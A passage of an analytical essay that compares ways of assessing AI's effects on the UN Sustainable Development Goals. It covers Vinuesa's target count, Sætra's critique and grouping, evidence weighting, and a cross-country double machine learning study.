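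Counting targets can also count the same benefit more than once. Sætra thought that AI's most important contribution was to innovation, which belongs to goal 9, and that innovation in turn helps with health, energy, water and most other things. Crediting AI again under each of those goals makes one gain look like many. This is defensible in a study of individual targets, since one invention can help with several, but it would be a mistake to read 134 helped targets as 134 separate benefits.

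Sætra's broadest complaint was about what he calls "isolationist" analysis, which looks at one application at a time and ignores the economic and political system around it. A tutoring program may help every pupil who uses it and still widen the gap between rich and poor countries if companies build it for the markets that pay best. In a later podcast interview, Pondering AI's *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that the benefits often go to individuals, while the major problems arise between groups and across society. Vinuesa's team did record such harms, including farm machinery that smallholders can't afford, and Sætra acknowledged that they were sometimes aware of the issue. But their method provides no way to weigh a local benefit against a wider harm.

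### Direct and indirect effects

In his alternative, Sætra worked mainly with the 17 goals. For each one, he asked whether AI affects it directly or through another goal, and whether progress on it would have "ripple effects" on the rest. He also looked at effects at the micro, meso and macro levels. In his example, AI speeds up a country's economic growth (meso) but widens the gap between that country and others (macro) and between rich and poor people within it (micro). He then sorted the goals into five groups.

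| Sætra's assessment of AI's effect | Goals |
|---|---|
| Large, with strong effects on other goals | Work and growth; industry and innovation |
| Direct, with some effects on other goals | Health; education; cities; peace and institutions |
| Direct, with limited effects on other goals | Gender equality; inequality; climate |
| Large but mainly indirect | Poverty; hunger; consumption and production |
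| Small or none | Water; energy; oceans; life on land; partnerships |

The goal on poverty shows how much the two methods can differ. Vinuesa's team found that AI could help with all seven of its targets. Sætra attributed almost all of this to economic growth, so he thought the effect on poverty depended mainly on who benefits from that growth. Citing the rising share of wealth held by the richest 1%, he concluded that AI, as companies now develop it, is unlikely to end poverty. He added that poverty is partly relative, so growth that increases inequality can leave more people relatively poor.

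Sætra's correction is useful, but it leaves some things out. Target 1.1 uses a fixed income line, so a country can meet the target while its inequality rises. Using satellite images to direct aid to poor areas doesn't depend on growth, and Sætra doesn't discuss this use under Goal 1.

Sætra's groups also depend on one person's judgement, whereas at least two people assessed each goal in the 2020 study. He called the framework tentative and set no threshold for a "high" impact. He put energy in the lowest group even though he described AI's effects on energy systems as non-negligible and thought that better access to energy would promote industry and growth. Someone else could accept all of his arguments and still put energy in the same group as poverty.

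### What the weighting repairs

The simple count also treats a speculative paper the same as a rigorous one, a weakness that the weighted results address. By the figures that Sætra quotes from the study, AI could hinder 33% of the 12 targets for life on land, but only 8% after weighting. That is four targets with a combined weight of 1, so each must have the minimum weight of 0.25. Every harm to life on land that the team recorded therefore rests on purely theoretical or speculative work.

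But the weights reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A rigorous study of a tiny benefit scores 1, and a speculative paper about a catastrophe scores 0.25. Weighting may worsen the problem Sætra raised, because the harms that worry him most are hard to study with data. He objected to the team's strong preference for empirical evidence because he thought nobody could find it for all of AI's indirect, long-term consequences.

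The best evidence has an average weight of about 0.90 for benefits and 0.66 for harms. This gap may reflect what researchers are able to study, as the team suspected. Researchers can test whether a program classifies vegetation correctly by comparing its answers with a set of known ones. Showing that AI has polarised a country's politics would take years of data and some way of separating the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened in that time.

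The scoring rule has another flaw. It counts only the best source in each direction, so weak sources can't add up, but each extra source still raises the chance of finding a strong one.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being in class A, independently of the others. A target with one source then has a 20% chance of the top score. With five sources, the chance that none is in class A is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance of the top score is 67%. If all other sources are in class C, with a weight of 0.5, the average score is 0.60 for targets with one source and 0.84 for targets with five.

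The quality of the literature is the same in both cases, and only the number of sources differs. The resulting gap of 0.24 matches the real one between benefits and harms by coincidence. The example shows that unequal searching could have caused the real gap, though not that it did. Readers could count the sources per target in the published references. If the benefits have many more than the harms, a fairer comparison would score the same number of randomly chosen sources for each.

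### A score that looks like a share of targets

Vinuesa's team gave the weighted results as percentages, which are easy to misread as shares of targets. Sætra wrote that the team had found a positive influence on 70% of the climate action targets, but that goal has five targets, and 70% of five is three and a half. The figure is a weighted score, which two targets with class A evidence, two with class B and one with none would produce.

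Sætra gave both the unweighted and weighted figures for the goal on work and growth, writing that AI could benefit 92% of the targets, or 77% "with proof". He apparently thought the first covered effects the team had imagined and the second covered effects they had proved, but both require published evidence. The weighted figure also can't be a count of proven cases, because 77% of the goal's 12 targets is about 9.25, which isn't a whole number.

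For most goals, Sætra gave only the weighted score, which made the harms look rarer than Vinuesa's team had found. He wrote that AI negatively affects "only 43%" of the poverty targets. Vinuesa and his co-authors reported that weighting had lowered this share by 43 percentage points. Sætra's 43% must be the weighted share, because subtracting 43 points from it would leave zero, which is impossible when the lowest weight is 0.25. The unweighted share was therefore 86%, or six of the seven targets. For water, adding the reported drop of 35 points to Sætra's 28% gives 63%, or five of the eight targets.

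Sætra accused the study of neglecting harms, but it had recorded twice as many under poverty as he reported. His main objections still hold, because none depends on these percentages. The study's wording also made his mistake more likely. Vinuesa and his co-authors described the effect of weighting as a "reduction of positively affected targets from 79% to 71%", although no target had stopped being affected. It would have been clearer to call the result an evidence score of 71 out of 100.

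### The count as a map of the evidence

The best defence of the count is that it maps where published evidence exists, as the team intended. Their diagrams have a block for every target, so research funders can see which targets have no recorded evidence of harm, and the evidence classes show where the existing evidence is weak. The team had cautioned against reading a blank block as proof of no link, and their caveat about interactions among targets is close to Sætra's point.

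Sætra called the two approaches complementary and said both are necessary, which seems right. His questions about indirect effects and inequality are easier to answer with a list of documented links to start from, and the list is of limited use until someone asks which links matter. The totals of 134 and 59 leave out most of what makes the list useful, which is the specific targets and the quality of the evidence for each.

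### From targets to indicators

Six of the ten authors returned to the subject with two new colleagues in *Assessing whether artificial intelligence is an enabler or an inhibitor of sustainability* (Gupta, Langhans and colleagues, 2021). The paper summarised a panel discussion organised by KTH, the AI Sustainability Center and MIT. One of the discussion's four themes was how to measure the relevance of digitalisation and AI to the SDG indicators.

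Indicators could help with Sætra's objection about size. The main indicator for target 1.1 is the share of people living below the international poverty line, and researchers can at least ask how much AI has changed it. Indicators would help less with double counting, because an innovation that raises incomes could improve the figures for both poverty and hunger. They would show who benefits only if statisticians broke them down by income, sex or region.

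The panel met to set research priorities, with an emphasis on transport, so the paper is better evidence that its authors saw the problem than that they solved it. The speakers agreed that researchers should look beyond single sectors and study AI's effects on society, the economy and the environment together, a view Sætra could have shared. *The Digitalization Sustainability Matrix* describes a workshop tool that experts use to consider what role digitalisation and AI could play for the indicators. The resulting map is more detailed, but it still depends on the experts' judgement.

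### Looking for measured gains

A different approach is to check whether countries with more AI have made more progress on the goals. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 69 countries from 2000 to 2023 in *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap*, which covered seven goals: health, education, energy, industry, cities, consumption and production, and climate.

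Rich countries tend to have both more AI and better schools, so a simple correlation would be misleading. Wu's team used a method called double machine learning to deal with this. They trained one model to predict a country's score on a goal from eight national characteristics, including income, population and government efficiency. They trained another to predict its level of AI development from the same eight, and then compared what the two models had failed to predict:

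β = E[(Y − Ŷ)(T − T̂)] / E[(T − T̂)²]

Here Y is the score on the goal, T is the level of AI development, Ŷ and T̂ are their predicted values, and E is an average over countries and years. β is positive if countries with more AI than predicted also score higher on the goal than predicted. The full version also allowed for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

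Wu and colleagues found gains in education, energy and industry whichever prediction algorithm they used. The result for cities was positive in the main analysis but turned negative with other algorithms, and the result for health also varied. They found no robust gains for climate or for consumption and production. Countries with more AI used less energy per unit of output but also had less green innovation. The team took this as a sign that AI makes existing systems more efficient without transforming them.

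These results partly support the 2020 count, in which Vinuesa's team recorded a possible benefit for every target under the education, energy and industry goals. The climate goal had a weighted score of 70% for benefits, but Wu's team found no reliable national gain there, so promising tools in the literature don't necessarily lead to progress that shows up in national statistics. The energy result is also hard to reconcile with Sætra's decision to put that goal in his lowest group.

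The gains look small in developed countries, where β was 1.7 for education, 2.8 for energy and 0.8 for industry. The AI index runs from 0 to 1, so if these coefficients are in the units of the published scores, moving from the bottom of the index to the top would add less than three points on any of the three goals. The average education score was 49. In countries with low human development, the estimate for education was much larger, at 11.6, but that group consisted only of India, Morocco and Pakistan.

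Wu's team also projected progress to 2100. In their most favourable scenario, the average score across the seven goals rises from 64.5 in 2024 to 64.9 in 2100, and fast AI development ends 0.4 points ahead of slow development. Both differences are negligible over more than 75 years.

Another weakness is that the study is observational, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that corruption, financial crises or the pandemic may have influenced the results. Their AI index also combines AI patents and publications with industrial robots, secure internet servers, research staff and general readiness for new technology, so it partly measures how technologically advanced a country is. This could explain some of the index's link with the industry and innovation goal, since the UN's indicators for that goal also include the number of researchers.

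The climate result is adjusted for national characteristics that include carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of clean energy. Changing a country's emissions is one of the main ways AI could affect the climate goal, so adjusting for emissions removes much of that effect from the estimate. The lack of an estimated climate gain is therefore weaker evidence against AI than it first appears.

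Wu's team did not include the goals on poverty and inequality, and national averages can't show who within a country gained. The study therefore can't test Sætra's main worry, that AI may help a country as a whole while leaving its poorest people further behind.
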